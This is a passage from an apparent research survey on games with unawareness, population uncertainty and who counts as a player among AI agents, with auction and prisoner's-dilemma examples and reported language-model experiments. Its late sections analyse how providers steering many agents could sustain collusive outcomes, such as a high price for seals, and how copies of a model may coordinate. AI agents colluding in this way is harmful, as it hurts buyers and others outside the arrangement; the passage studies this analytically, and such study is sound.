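Feinberg proved that an extended Nash equilibrium always exists in a game with unawareness if everyone moves once, at the same time, and the real game has finitely many players and actions. The proof works even though there can be infinitely many different views, because each view involves only a finite game. When everyone is aware of everything, the extended equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria.

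For games with several moves, Halpern and Rêgo define a generalized Nash equilibrium, in which a player has one strategy for each game it might believe in, and each strategy must be a best response within that game. They proved that every one of their games has such an equilibrium. For the proof, they build a standard game that begins with a chance event picking one of the perceived games. Each version of a player gets its usual payoff if chance picks the game it believes in, and 0 otherwise, so it does best by playing as if its own game were the real one.

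Some generalized equilibria rest on threats that nobody would carry out. Rêgo and Halpern extended the existence proof to a stricter solution that rules out such threats. A traditional defence of these threats is that a player could write a program to play the whole game and then walk away, so the threat would be carried out automatically. Rêgo and Halpern answer that a player who may discover new moves cannot write the whole program in advance. The player would have to come back to rewrite it, and could then drop the threat.

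Hypergame theorists use a more demanding test. According to Trencsenyi and colleagues, a combination of actions is a hypergame Nash equilibrium if it is an ordinary Nash equilibrium in the game as each party perceives it. In Feinberg's example, the pair a2 and b1 passes because it is an equilibrium in both the whole table and the table without a3. The pair a3 and b3 fails because Alice would switch to a2 if she knew Bob was playing b3.

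A hypergame equilibrium may not exist. In the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, the player who has never heard of scissors perceives a game whose only equilibrium is for both sides to play paper. In the full game, the only equilibrium is for both sides to choose at random among all three moves. The two games share no equilibrium, so this example has no hypergame equilibrium. It does have an extended Nash equilibrium. If the better-informed player knows that the other is unaware of scissors, then in that equilibrium the better-informed player plays scissors and the other plays paper.

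The stricter test shows whether the parties would have any reason to doubt their own views of the game. *Single-Leader-Multiple-Followers Stackelberg Security Game with Hypergame Framework* (2021) uses the term "cognitive stability" for when each player continues to trust its current understanding. In *Hypergames and Cyber-Physical Security for Control Systems* (2018), a solution counts as stable if each side correctly perceives the other's move. The two sides can meet that condition even if they perceive quite different games. Alice and Bob do not meet it when they play a3 and b3, because Alice expected b2.

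### Play that changes the game

Alice would probably not make the same mistake twice. *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (Schipper, 2021) builds a theory around this problem. In its first example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it to a worker. She has thought of two things the worker might do, and she would rather delegate in either case. The worker has a third option that she has never thought of. He prefers it to the other two, and it gives him a payoff of 10 and her a payoff of 0.

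The manager delegates, and the worker takes the third option. Schipper made the example so simple that all the solutions theorists had proposed for such games, including Feinberg's and Halpern and Rêgo's, give the same answer. He still refuses to call this outcome an equilibrium, because it cannot last. The manager has now seen the third option, so their next meeting is a different game, in which her only rational choice is to do the job herself. After that, neither has anything left to discover, so neither changes course again.

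Schipper calls a game "self-destroying" if rational play changes some player's picture of it, as happens in the manager's first encounter. A self-confirming game is one where play leaves everyone's picture as it was. He defines a self-confirming equilibrium by three conditions:

- No player becomes aware of anything new during play.
- Every choice that players actually face is a best choice, given their beliefs.
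- Nothing that players observe contradicts those beliefs.

All three conditions concern only what happens along the path the players actually take, so a player can be completely wrong about what would have happened on another path.

Schipper models repeated encounters by replacing the game after each round with a new version in which everyone starts out aware of whatever the last round revealed. Awareness can only grow from one version to the next, and a finite game has only so much to discover, so the process can't return to an earlier version and must eventually reach a self-confirming game. He proved that, for every finite game, some such process uses only rationalizable play and ends in a game with a self-confirming equilibrium. Rationalizable play means, roughly, that players respond sensibly to what they expect, and expect others to do the same for as long as the evidence allows.

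The theorem also requires that the same players meet every time and never forget what they have discovered. Each player must try to do well in the current round without planning for later ones, and must learn its own payoff when the round ends. Players can overlook real possibilities but must not imagine ones that do not exist. Schipper does not model how players learn to predict each other once discovery has stopped, and relies instead on earlier work on learning in ordinary games.

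A player who does plan ahead may reveal something on purpose. Schipper shows this by treating two rounds as a single longer game. Two people want to coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. The first can also stay out for a payoff of 2, an option the second has never thought of. In round one he stays out, only so that she learns the option exists. In round two he joins in. She can now reason that he would not have given up the 2 unless he expected to get his preferred result, so she goes along with it.

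### Mistakes that nobody finds

A game can be self-confirming even if some players don't fully understand it. In a second version of the delegation example, the manager has an extra move that the worker has never thought of. She can use it only if he handles the job in one particular way, and the result would be the best possible for both of them. Because he doesn't know about her move, the third option still looks better to him, and he never gives her the chance to use it. She learns about his option in the first round but he never learns about hers, and Schipper shows that their views of the game stop changing after that.

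A single irrational choice could have led to a better outcome. If the worker had once handled the job that way, the manager would have used her extra move, and he would have seen it. Both would then have had good reason to repeat those choices. She would have remained unaware of his third option, since he would no longer have wanted to use it. Schipper thinks that in most real interactions, somebody probably remains unaware of something.

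Such a mistake can last even when the players' interests don't conflict. In another of Schipper's examples, two partners always receive the same payoff. The first can stop the game, which gives them 4 each, or continue. If he continues, he can either take a gamble that pays 5 or 0, depending on what his partner does, or take an action that he thinks is certain to pay 3. That action might in fact give his partner a further move that he has never thought of, but he never tries it because stopping pays more than 3. His partner knows the whole game, but she has no way within it to tell him about the move.

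He might try it if he suspected that something was missing. Schipper represents this suspicion with placeholder moves, like those of Halpern and Rêgo. If the first partner guesses that the unknown move is good enough, he takes the action, discovers what the move is and keeps choosing it. In a repeated game, even a modest suspicion might justify a trial, which would lower his payoff from 4 to 3 for only one round. If the hidden move were worth 6, he would gain 2 in every later round. The players in Schipper's theorem would ignore those later gains because they consider only the current round.

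Alice's mistake about Bob could also last, depending on what they play. Feinberg considers what happens if they meet twice. If Alice uses a3 in the first round, she can assume that Bob will know about it in the second. If Bob plays b3, she can infer that he knew about a3 all along, because he would have no reason to play b3 if he thought she had only two actions. But if they play a2 and b1, Alice has no such reason to change her mind. She can go on for years believing that Bob has never thought of a3, and the belief won't hurt her until she tries to take advantage of it.

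Applying these results to trained AI agents is an inference, because Schipper's players are idealised reasoners in small games, but the same thing could plausibly happen to the purchasing agent. Suppose it always pays in advance because it has never thought of asking to pay on delivery. The seals arrive each time, and after a thousand orders the agent's records contain no sign that anything is wrong. If its developers train the next version on those records, that version may well pick up the same habit. The company will discover the mistake only when a seller takes the money and disappears.

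A good record is weak evidence that an agent understands its situation, unless the record includes cases where misunderstanding it would have led to a bad result. The agent's choices determine whether the record includes such cases. For example, an agent that never asks sellers for different terms will never find out which terms they would have accepted.

Software may also fail to meet the theorem's conditions. Some agents start each job with no memory of the last one. A manager like that would delegate to the same worker every morning and get 0 every time, because she would not remember what she had discovered. The theorem also assumes that the players stay the same, so it does not cover a purchasing agent that deals with new sellers every week in an open marketplace. Schipper keeps the players fixed because, with changing partners, each player would also have to keep track of how many of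 the others were aware of what.

### Does equilibrium ask too much?

Critics of equilibrium can fairly ask why players in an unfamiliar game should predict one another correctly. One of the usual answers Rêgo and Halpern discuss is that players can calculate the equilibrium. A player who is unaware of parts of the game can calculate only the part of the equilibrium that involves things it has thought of, though that may be enough if the game has just one equilibrium. Another answer is that players learn the equilibrium by repeating the game. This does not always work even in ordinary games, and when players are unaware of parts of the game, repetition may change the game itself.

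They think a third answer fares better. Suppose there is a large population for each player in each state of awareness, and one member of each population is drawn to play a single round. If everyone follows the equilibrium, nobody who is drawn has a reason to do anything else, given their beliefs. This could describe a market full of agents that each make one purchase, but not two firms that deal with each other every month and remember what happened.

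In earlier work with Aviad Heifetz and Martin Meier, Schipper had gone further, rejecting equilibrium altogether for games with unawareness and using rationalizability instead. Rationalizability requires players to respond sensibly to sensible predictions, but the predictions don't have to be correct.

Feinberg's example shows how much this weaker assumption gives up. In the table without a3, the imagined Bob might sensibly play either b1 or b2. Alice's best response in the whole table is a2 if she thinks b2 has less than a one in three chance, and a3 if she thinks it is more likely than that. The real Bob can therefore expect either a2 or a3, and he answers with b1 or b3. This leaves four possible outcomes out of nine:

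| Alice plays | Bob plays | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a2 | b1 | 2 | 2 |
| a2 | b3 | 2 | 1 |
| a3 | b1 | 1 | 0 |
| a3 | b3 | 0 | 1 |

Rationalizability doesn't determine which of the four outcomes will happen. It does rule out the payoff of 4 that tempted Alice to play a3, because the real Bob never plays b2. If the table had been common knowledge, the same method would have left only a2 and b1, so Alice's one mistaken belief is why there are four possible outcomes instead of one.

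Rêgo and Halpern prove that in any ordinary game where everyone moves once, at the same time, any combination of rationalizable actions can be made a generalized Nash equilibrium by giving the players suitable perceived games. A theorist who can freely choose what the players believe about the game can therefore use equilibrium to explain anything that rationalizability allows. Equilibrium makes a sharper prediction only if the theorist has independent evidence of how each player sees the game.

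Schipper now uses both ideas, assuming rationalizable play while the players are still discovering the game and looking for an equilibrium only after their awareness has stopped changing. Even rationalizability may be too demanding for a newcomer, who has to assume that the others are rational and that they assume the same of everyone else. Schipper therefore also considers a weaker version, in which players choose rationally but assume nothing about whether others do. More self-confirming games are then possible, so it is harder to predict which mistakes will last.

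## Not knowing how many others are playing, or that they exist

In most of the examples so far, each player at least knew who else was playing, but a buyer in an open market often doesn't. Suppose a seller has one lot of 10,000 seals left and asks for sealed offers. The highest offer wins, and the winner pays what it offered. The purchasing agent has received the invitation but can't see who else received it.

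If an agent knows there may be other bidders, it can assign a probability to each possible number of them, and game theorists have worked out in some detail how it should bid. The agent can't assign these probabilities if it has never considered that anyone else might be bidding.

### What a player can learn from taking part

Not knowing how many others are playing is the milder problem, which economists call population uncertainty. Roger Myerson set out a general theory of it in *Population Uncertainty and Poisson Games* (1998). In his games, the number of players is random. The players know the probability of each possible number but must act without learning the actual one.

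A player's own presence in a game is evidence about how many players there are. Milchtaich (2004), in *Random-Player Games*, imagines a game that is equally likely to have one player or a million identical players. An outside observer should put the probability of a million players at one half, but a player should put the odds at a million to one in favor of it, because a million players would be in that position if the game is large and only one if it is small.

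The general rule is short. Let γₙ be the outsider's probability that there are n players, and let λ be the average number of players. A player should then believe that there are n players in total, itself included, with probability

pₙ = nγₙ / λ

Suppose half of all auctions like this one have two bidders and the other half have five. The average number of bidders is 3.5, so a bidder should give the two-bidder case a probability of 2 × 0.5 / 3.5 = 2/7 and the five-bidder case 5/7. An agent that used a marketplace's fifty-fifty figure would underestimate its competition.

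Myerson studied Poisson games in particular, in which the probability of exactly k players is e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!. This is the only distribution for which a player's belief about the number of other players is the same as an outsider's belief about the total. For example, if an outsider expects three bidders, each bidder expects three rivals. Myerson called this property environmental equivalence.

The formula is convenient, and it also has a mathematical basis. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2021) proves that games with many potential players, each with a small and independent chance of taking part, approach Poisson games as the pool grows. In its main example, traffic, the number of cars passing a point in Dublin in ten minutes roughly followed a Poisson distribution over two years of Thursday mornings. The market for seals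 might look similar if thousands of companies could need some this week but few do. It would not if a fire at a large factory sent them all looking for seals on the same day.

Myerson also pointed out that population uncertainty forces theorists to treat players of the same kind alike. An ordinary equilibrium can assign a different action to each named player. But players who don't know who has turned up can't link actions to names. They can only form expectations about kinds of player, such as "a bidder who badly needs seals". Two bidders of the same kind must therefore follow the same rule, although that rule may be to randomise. In two equilibria of the price negotiation, one side held firm and the other gave way, which worked because everyone could tell the buyer from the seller. Two identical strangers could not settle who should give way, so only the third equilibrium, in which each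 gives way two times in three, would be left.

### How much to offer

Suppose each buyer's value for a seal is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 dollar and doesn't depend on the other buyers' values. The pump company's value is 0.80. If everyone knows that there are n bidders, in equilibrium each bids (n − 1)/n of its value. The purchasing agent bids 0.40 against one rival and 0.64 against four, because a low bid is more likely to lose when there are more rivals.

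Zeng (2026), in *Identity-Compatible Auctions*, calls a game "lit" if the players learn how many of them there are and "dark" if they don't. In a lit auction, the agent can bid 0.40 or 0.64 depending on the number of players. In a dark auction, it has to choose a single bid for both numbers of players. If it thinks they are equally likely, it should bid about 0.48, which is less than the simple average of 0.52.

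To see why, let G(v) be the chance that a bidder with value v has the highest value. A single rival has a lower value with probability v, and four rivals all do with probability v⁴, so G(v) = ½v + ½v⁴. Suppose everyone follows the same rule b(v), with higher values leading to higher bids. A bidder with value v who bids as if its value were x gains (v − b(x))G(x) on average. In equilibrium x = v must be the best choice, so the slope of that expression is zero there, which gives

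(b(v)G(v))′ = vG′(v)

Integrating from 0 to v and dividing by G(v) gives

b(v) = [½v × (v/2) + ½v⁴ × (4v/5)] / [½v + ½v⁴]

The terms v/2 and 4v/5 are the bids when the number of rivals is known. The bid when the number is hidden is therefore an average of the two, each weighted by the probability of that number of rivals times the chance of winning against them.

| Rivals | Probability | Chance of winning at 0.80 | Product | Weight | Bid if the number were known |
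|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The case with one rival gets more weight because the agent pays its bid only if it wins, and it wins more often against one rival than against four. This calculation assumes that the fifty-fifty odds are the agent's own. If they were an outsider's, the agent's probabilities of facing one and four rivals would be 2/7 and 5/7, and it should bid about 0.53.

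Zeng proves that, under standard assumptions, lit and dark auctions can earn the seller the same amount on average, although hiding the number of bidders becomes valuable if a seller can pose as extra bidders. Human bidders don't follow the theory exactly. In *Resolving Uncertainty about the Number of Bidders in Independent Private-Value Auctions*, Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) found that sellers earned more when the number stayed hidden, and that fewer than half of the bids met the theory's strict requirements. In *Information Effects in Multi-Unit Dutch Auctions*, Buchanan, Gjerstad and Porter (2015) ran auctions in which the price fell until somebody bought. Telling people how many bidders there were lowered their bids, provided they couldn't see how many units were left.

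Firms face a similar problem in De Sinopoli, Künstler and colleagues' *Poisson–Cournot games* (2022), where they choose their output without knowing how many others are in the market. The price is 1 minus total output and can't fall below zero. A firm's own presence suggests that others are present too, which is a reason to produce less. But if the market is very crowded, the price will be zero whatever the firm does, so it can plan for the case in which few others are present.

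Either effect can be stronger. In one of their examples, each potential firm is active with probability one half. With two potential firms, an active firm produces 2/5, less than the 1/2 it would produce if it knew it was alone. With six, so that three are active on average, it produces 16/57, or about 0.28, compared with 0.25 for each of three firms that know their number. In the Poisson version with no production costs, every equilibrium has this kind of overproduction once the expected number of firms is three or more. Buyers benefit from it on average.

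The averaging rule for bids also fails if buyers are unsure about something that affects them all. Suppose the seals may be defective, and each bidder has its own rough estimate of their quality. Winning is then bad news about the seals, because it suggests that everyone else's estimate was lower. Economists call this the winner's curse. When the number of bidders is known, the curse is weaker for higher bids. *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors* (Lauermann and Speit, 2023) shows that when the number is hidden, very low bids are largely unaffected too, and the curse is strongest for bids in the middle. A very low bid tends to win when there are hardly any other bidders, so winning with one reveals little about the seals.

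As a result, bidders with higher estimates do not necessarily bid more. In Lauermann and Speit's numerical example, bids still rise with estimates when bidders expect five rivals, but not when they expect nine. If bids can be any amount and the expected number of rivals is large enough, there is no equilibrium. If bids must move in small steps, such as cents, bidders with low estimates bunch on two neighbouring bids. An agent that had learned to bid against a known number of rivals could bid badly when the number is unknown.

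### Rivals the agent has never thought of

Now suppose the quality of the seals is not in doubt and the purchasing agent has four rivals but has thought of only one. It bids 0.40. Its rivals know there are five bidders, assume everyone else knows it too, and bid four fifths of their values. Each of them bids less than 0.40 only if its value is below 0.50, so the agent beats all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it had known about all four, it would have bid 0.64 and won with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

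The agent believes it has one rival when it has four, so it expects to win 80% of the time and gain an average of 32 cents a seal, counting a loss as zero. It actually gains an average of 2.5 cents, compared with 6.6 cents if it had bid 64 cents. An agent that makes the opposite mistake, believing it has four rivals when it has one that bids half its value, would bid 64 cents and always win, but it would gain 16 cents a seal instead of an average of 32. On these numbers, imagining three extra rivals costs more than missing three real ones, but the reverse could easily be true for a company whose production line stops without seals.

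An agent that had assigned even a small probability to having four rivals could raise that probability after each loss. The unaware agent can't, but its results should still look strange. A bidder that values the seals at 0.80 and believes it has one rival should expect to lose five auctions in a row about once in 3,000 tries. With four rivals, it does so 72% of the time. An agent that kept records could notice that something was wrong, but it couldn't tell what from the losses alone. It might decide that its one rival was unusually keen, and a bid based on that assumption might not be a good one against four rivals.

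### Carol and the road works

A missing player can also spoil a plan without competing for anything. In an example from *Games with Unawareness*, Alice, a baker, has agreed to supply Bob's coffee shop on Monday for a price of 5. If she delivers on Tuesday instead, Bob pays only 2, unless something unforeseen and beyond her control stopped her from delivering on Monday, in which case he still pays 5.

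| What happens | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| The goods arrive on Monday | 5 − 4 = 1 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Alice delivers on Tuesday with no excuse | 2 − 2 = 0 | 3 − 2 = 1 |
| Monday's goods are ruined on the way and Alice bakes again for Tuesday | 5 − 6 = −1 | 3 − 5 = −2 |
| Alice learns of a problem in time and bakes only for Tuesday | 5 − 2 = 3 | 3 − 5 = −2 |

Early on Monday, Bob sees major road works that Alice has no reason to expect. He thinks a delivery has a 50% chance of getting through. If he calls her, she will use the clause and bake on Tuesday, leaving him with −2. He says nothing, because she will then set out as planned and his expected payoff will be ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0.

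Bob has never considered Carol, who works for Alice and lives near the road works. Carol gains 1 by reporting them, so she texts Alice. Alice bakes for Tuesday and gets 3, and Bob gets −2.

Bob's reasoning was sound for the game he had in mind. Knowing about Carol would have corrected his forecast but wouldn't have saved him any money that morning, because once she texts Alice, he gets −2 whether he calls or not. Feinberg adds that Alice might do even better if she discovered that Bob had known and kept quiet. If her gain came at Bob's expense, his silence would have left him worse off.

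When Bob expected 0, he was in effect assuming that Carol would keep quiet, even though he had never thought of her. Feinberg's condition C4 builds the same kind of assumption into games where everyone moves once. It requires perceived payoffs to match those of the full game for some choice of actions by the missing players. For example, the purchasing agent that overlooked three rivals perceived the payoffs of an auction in which those three bid nothing.

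Feinberg lets the missing players' assumed actions differ from one combination of the visible players' actions to the next. An agent's payoffs could therefore be those it would get against a rival that stays out when the agent bids low but outbids the agent's high bids. C4 ensures that each payoff is possible on its own, but the missing players might never behave in the way that the payoffs together imply.

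An agent can estimate its payoffs accurately and still not know that another player exists. Suppose the price of seals rises every Friday because another company's agent places a large order that day. The purchasing agent might treat the Friday price as a fixed fact about the market and sensibly buy on Thursdays. This works as long as the other agent keeps ordering on Fridays. If that agent notices the Thursday orders and moves its own to Wednesday, the purchasing agent's payoffs change for no reason it can see.

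Carol's case also applies to purchasing. Suppose the agent learns that another seal factory has closed and tries to agree a price before the seller's agent finds out. Its plan depends on everyone who could pass on the news staying silent, including a price-alert service it has never heard of. A list of rival buyers wouldn't help, because the service isn't a buyer, so the agent would need to ask who else could change what the seller knows.

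### Experiments with changing groups of agents

In an open multi-agent system, the membership or tasks can change while the agents are running. The idea is more than twenty years old, but most tests of language-model agents still use closed groups. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of such systems, covers 44 benchmark studies, 42 of which fix the members in advance. The other two let the system start some new agents as it runs, all under one administrator. Such tests provide little evidence about how agents cope with unfamiliar agents that join from outside.

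One competition tests this directly. *Second MOASEI Competition at AAMAS'2026* (Patino, Billings and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which agents come and go while fighting wildfires, and defenders protect a network against a changing team of attackers. Eight teams registered for the 2026 contest, but only one submitted a final entry, for a ride-sharing task in which the passengers change but the drivers stay the same. Over 213 runs, the entry completed an average of 13.6 trips, compared with 15.4 for a simple greedy rule and 7.4 for random choices. The 2025 contest received four entries, all for the tasks with changing agents. In the wildfire task, the best entry did about as well as the best simple rule.

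Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report a stronger result for robots in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*. They trained robots to work together to catch a moving target, then tested them with teammates that had learned by other methods and for other rewards. The team's size could also change during a chase. The new training method, which keeps widening the range of partners and surroundings, beat every method they compared it with. It also worked on real drones and four-legged robots without further training. However, all the teammates were trying to catch the same target, so the result doesn't show how an agent would cope with an unexpected competitor.

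The robot study belongs partly to ad hoc teamwork, a field in which agents cooperate with strangers without agreeing on anything beforehand. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) extends the approach to language models, which have to coordinate in ordinary language with no shared training or protocol. Agents in this field commonly start with a list of possible teammate types and update their beliefs about which type they have met, much as Harsanyi's players do. Later versions, including one described in *Shapley Machine* (2025), allow the team's membership to change.

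Changing membership also makes it harder to judge how well an agent has learned. Learning theorists often compare a learner's results with those of the best fixed choice in hindsight. According to *Bandit Learning in General Open Multi-agent Systems* (2026), a single fixed standard seems inadequate when agents come and go. Existing agents' knowledge may also be of little use to a newcomer with different rewards.

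The auction experiments with language models come closer to the purchasing agent's problem, but they test other kinds of ignorance. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), a language model sets one seller's prices in a series of sealed-bid auctions for individual customers. Its uncertainty is mostly about its rivals' private information. It can't see their costs, profit margins or bids before it sets a price, but after each auction it learns who won and at what price.

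The models in *InfoBid* (2025) bid in second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. With full information, they bid exactly what they thought the item was worth and did not appear to reason about their competitors. Bidding one's own value is the best strategy in a second-price auction with private values, however many rivals there are, so the experiment can't show whether the models would have adjusted to more rivals. *InfoBid* suggests a first-price auction as a later test.

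In most of these studies, the agents' designers expected other players to be present. A robot may never have met a particular teammate, and a bidder may not see its rivals' costs, but both are designed on the assumption that those other players exist. The results are relevant to population uncertainty and unfamiliar partners, but they provide little evidence about players whose existence nobody suspected.

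The seal auction could test both. A researcher could give a language model a value of 0.80 and tell it that it has one rival, that it has four, or that the two are equally likely. A model that understood the game would bid about 0.40, 0.64 and 0.48 respectively, unless it expected its rivals to depart from the equilibrium. To look for unawareness, the researcher could repeat the earlier test on copies of the model, with a description of the sale that doesn't mention other buyers. If the copies that were first asked about other bidders offered more than the copies that weren't, the second group probably hadn't considered rivals.

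## Not knowing who stands behind an agent

The purchasing agent could count the other bidders in the seal auction correctly and still be wrong about how many players it faces. If it sees four other agents, they might work for four separate companies or all for one. A single advice service might guide all four, or the purchasing agent and the other four might all run on the same language model. The best bid depends on which of these is true.

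### Four ways to count the players

At least four entities could count as the player. The instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own instructions and memory. The model is the trained program that many instances share. The provider is the company that supplies the model or the advice. The fourth is the principal, such as the pump company.

Suppose the auction has the same rules and spread of values as before, and the purchasing agent again values a seal at 0.80.

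| Who decides for the other four agents | What the purchasing agent faces | Its best bid |
|---|---|---|
| Each instance, acting for a different company | Four separate rivals, each bidding four fifths of its value | 0.64 |
| One principal that sent all four | One rival, bidding half its value | 0.40 |
| One provider that advises four companies | The company with the highest value of the four, bidding half of it | 0.50 |
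| The model that all five agents share | Four rivals that follow whatever rule the purchasing agent follows | Close to 0 |

The bids of 0.64 and 0.40 are the earlier bids against four rivals and one rival, respectively. The provider wants to maximize its clients' combined gain, so it keeps three of them out and lets only the one with the highest value bid. If that client bids half its value, as it would against one ordinary rival, it never bids more than 0.50. The purchasing agent can then be sure of winning by bidding 0.50, for a gain of 30 cents a seal. A bid of 0.40 would win only 41% of the time and gain an average of 16 cents.

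If all five agents share a model and follow the same rule, the company with the highest value wins, no matter what fraction of its value the rule tells it to bid. All five would do better with a rule of bidding 1% than with one of bidding 80%. The purchasing agent would still win 41% of the time, but its average gain would rise from 6.6 cents a seal to about 32.

A bid near zero isn't a best response in the ordinary sense, though. If the others bid 1% of their values, the purchasing agent could win every time by offering 2 cents, and each of the others could reason the same way. The 1% rule makes sense only if an agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the copies will choose. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, associate this reasoning with evidential decision theory, which they think suits AI agents better than it suits people because two agents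 may use the same module to decide. The rival view, causal decision theory, tells an agent to ignore any correlation between its choice and the others' choices unless its choice causes them to act differently.

### When one provider advises both sides

A provider that instructs many clients can coordinate them without anyone settling that dispute, because a single decision-maker chooses for all of them. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) models this situation. A large population of clients plays many copies of the same game at once, and each client has a role in it, such as buyer or seller. Each client follows instructions from one guidance provider. Everyone knows what share of each role each provider guides, but a client can't tell which provider is advising its counterpart. A provider's payoff is the total of its clients' payoffs, so the providers are in effect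 playing a game against each other through their clients.

One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side can cooperate or defect. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | Cooperates | Defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperates** | −2, −2 | −5, 0 |
| **Defects** | 0, −5 | −4, −4 |

A player choosing alone does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Two such players therefore get −4 each, although they could have had −2.

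Now suppose a large provider guides 90% of the clients in each role and a small one guides the other 10%. The only equilibrium is for the large provider to tell all its clients to cooperate and for the small one to tell all of its clients to defect. The average payoffs are:

- Large provider: 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × (−5) = −2.3
- Small provider: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−4) = −0.4

The large provider can't improve on this. Its clients would average −4 if it told them all to defect, and −2.7 if it told one role to cooperate and the other to defect. Its clients meet each other nine times out of ten, so most of the harm from any defection it recommends falls on them. The small provider's clients nearly always meet the large provider's clients, who cooperate, and their average would drop from −0.4 to −2 if they cooperated too.

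A single client of the large provider would average −0.4 instead of −2.3 if it ignored its instructions and defected. Defecting is therefore best for each client, even though the provider, which is trying to help its clients, does best by cooperating. The result depends on clients following their instructions and staying with the large provider, although they would be better off with the small one. With these payoffs, the same instructions would remain an equilibrium as clients left, until the large provider's share fell below 60%.

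Shared guidance can leave the outcome of a single round unchanged. Shaki and colleagues proved that if every provider advises only one role, the clients' combined behaviour is a Nash equilibrium of the original game, and every such equilibrium can occur. A service that advised every seal buyer and no sellers would change nothing in a game between one buyer and one seller. New outcomes can arise only when a provider guides more than one role in the same interaction, such as both buyer and seller, or several bidders in one auction.

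A larger provider can do better or worse than a smaller one, depending on the game. In a game where three players split a prize among those who choose the majority action, the larger of two providers always does better. In another game, ten players compete for a prize that goes only to groups of exactly four who choose the same action. A provider with four players averages 12.25 per player, while one with five averages just under 10, because it can't use one of its players.

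### What providers could sustain over time

Providers can sustain far more outcomes when the same game repeats. Shaki and colleagues proved a result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. It covers any set of average payoffs that the providers could produce together and that gives each provider more than the others could hold it down to. If the providers care enough about the future, some set of strategies brings them as close as they like to those payoffs, and no provider can gain more than a tiny amount by deviating. Shaki and colleagues assumed that clients obey, that everyone knows the providers' shares, and that providers can see how often clients in each role take each action.

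The hard part of the proof is working out whom to punish. In the paper's example, three robbers (a planner, a burglar and a driver) are questioned, and each blames one of the other two. If each robber is blamed once, they all go free. If two blame the third, the third pays a fine and the other two earn a reward. There are three providers, and each guides 80% of the robbers in one role and 10% of those in each of the other roles. Suppose the providers have agreed on a circle of blame, and then 1% too many burglars name the planner. Any of the three providers could have caused the change, because each guides at least 10% of the burglars, although the one that guides 80% is an obvious suspect.

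The solution is to review providers one at a time. The provider under review occasionally gives its clients a test instruction, at random times the other providers can't predict. If another provider is cheating often enough to profit, some of its cheating will coincide with a test. The total change in behaviour will then be larger than the provider under review could have caused alone. This clears that provider, and the review moves on to the next one. If changes are too frequent but never that large, the other providers blame the one under review and punish it for a set number of rounds.

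This shows that such an arrangement could hold, but not that real providers would find it or want it. Shaki and colleagues call their paper forward-looking and say that developers typically optimise today's models to help one user at a time. Cooperation among providers could also harm everyone else. If the players were all sellers, they might sustain a high price for seals.

### Copies that have to guess

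Most agents that share a model have no provider coordinating them, so each must decide how much its own choice reveals about its counterpart's. Kundu and colleagues represent this with a number b, the probability that the other player would make the same change of plan. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose both players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. Defecting yields −4 if the other also defects and 0 if not, so its expected payoff is −4b. This is worse than the −2 from mutual cooperation whenever b is above one half. When b is zero, the method gives the ordinary Nash equilibrium.

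To see how language models handle this, the researchers gave nine models a single-round prisoner's dilemma with a score, from 0% to 100%, for how similar the other player was. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. With a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and switched to always cooperating at some point between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven of ten trials, and went back to defecting at higher scores. Each result comes from only ten trials.

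The models often failed to recognize when a score was meaningless. The researchers told five of them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, but only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B generally treated it as noise. Even these two cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Models also tended to overestimate how similar other models were to them. After reading another model's answers and reasoning on a very hard exam, they rated it at least 62% similar to themselves, although their actual answers agreed far less often. A counterpart could exploit these errors by inventing a score.

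An agent could also be unsure which copy of itself it is. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) imagine two agents in a prisoner's dilemma who first watch a simulation of themselves playing it. If the simulated agents have no simulation to watch, the real agents know they are real and defect. But suppose the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device does not run another. Then no agent can tell whether it is real or whether a copy of its counterpart is watching. Cooperation can be an equilibrium because only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs and each agent is very probably simulated.

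In that model, every copy reasons as a player. Kovarik and colleagues contrast it with an older literature on games between computer programs, in which only the people who submit the programs count as players. Both approaches assume capabilities that a purchasing agent on the open internet seldom has. The first requires a simulation that an agent can't distinguish from reality, and the second usually lets each program read the other's code.

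### Agents that give the same answer

Agents built on similar models may act alike without reasoning about copies. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment, one whose hypotheses and main analyses are published in advance. The experiment gave 301 people and 16 language models 12 open-ended tasks, such as naming a city or a colour. Depending on the instructions, participants either had to give any valid answer, or earned a reward for matching another participant of the same kind or for giving a different answer. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, with no memory of its other answers.

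The table gives the chance that two participants named the same thing, averaged over the questions.

| Task | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two models, averaged over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Match the other player | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Differ from the other player | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The models gave matching answers far more often than people did, even when nothing was at stake. They also responded to the reward, choosing the number 1 almost 80% of the time when they had to match but seldom when nothing was at stake. They were much better than people at matching when that was the goal, but much worse at giving different answers. Two copies of Gemma 3 27B gave the same answer 93% of the time even when the task was to differ.

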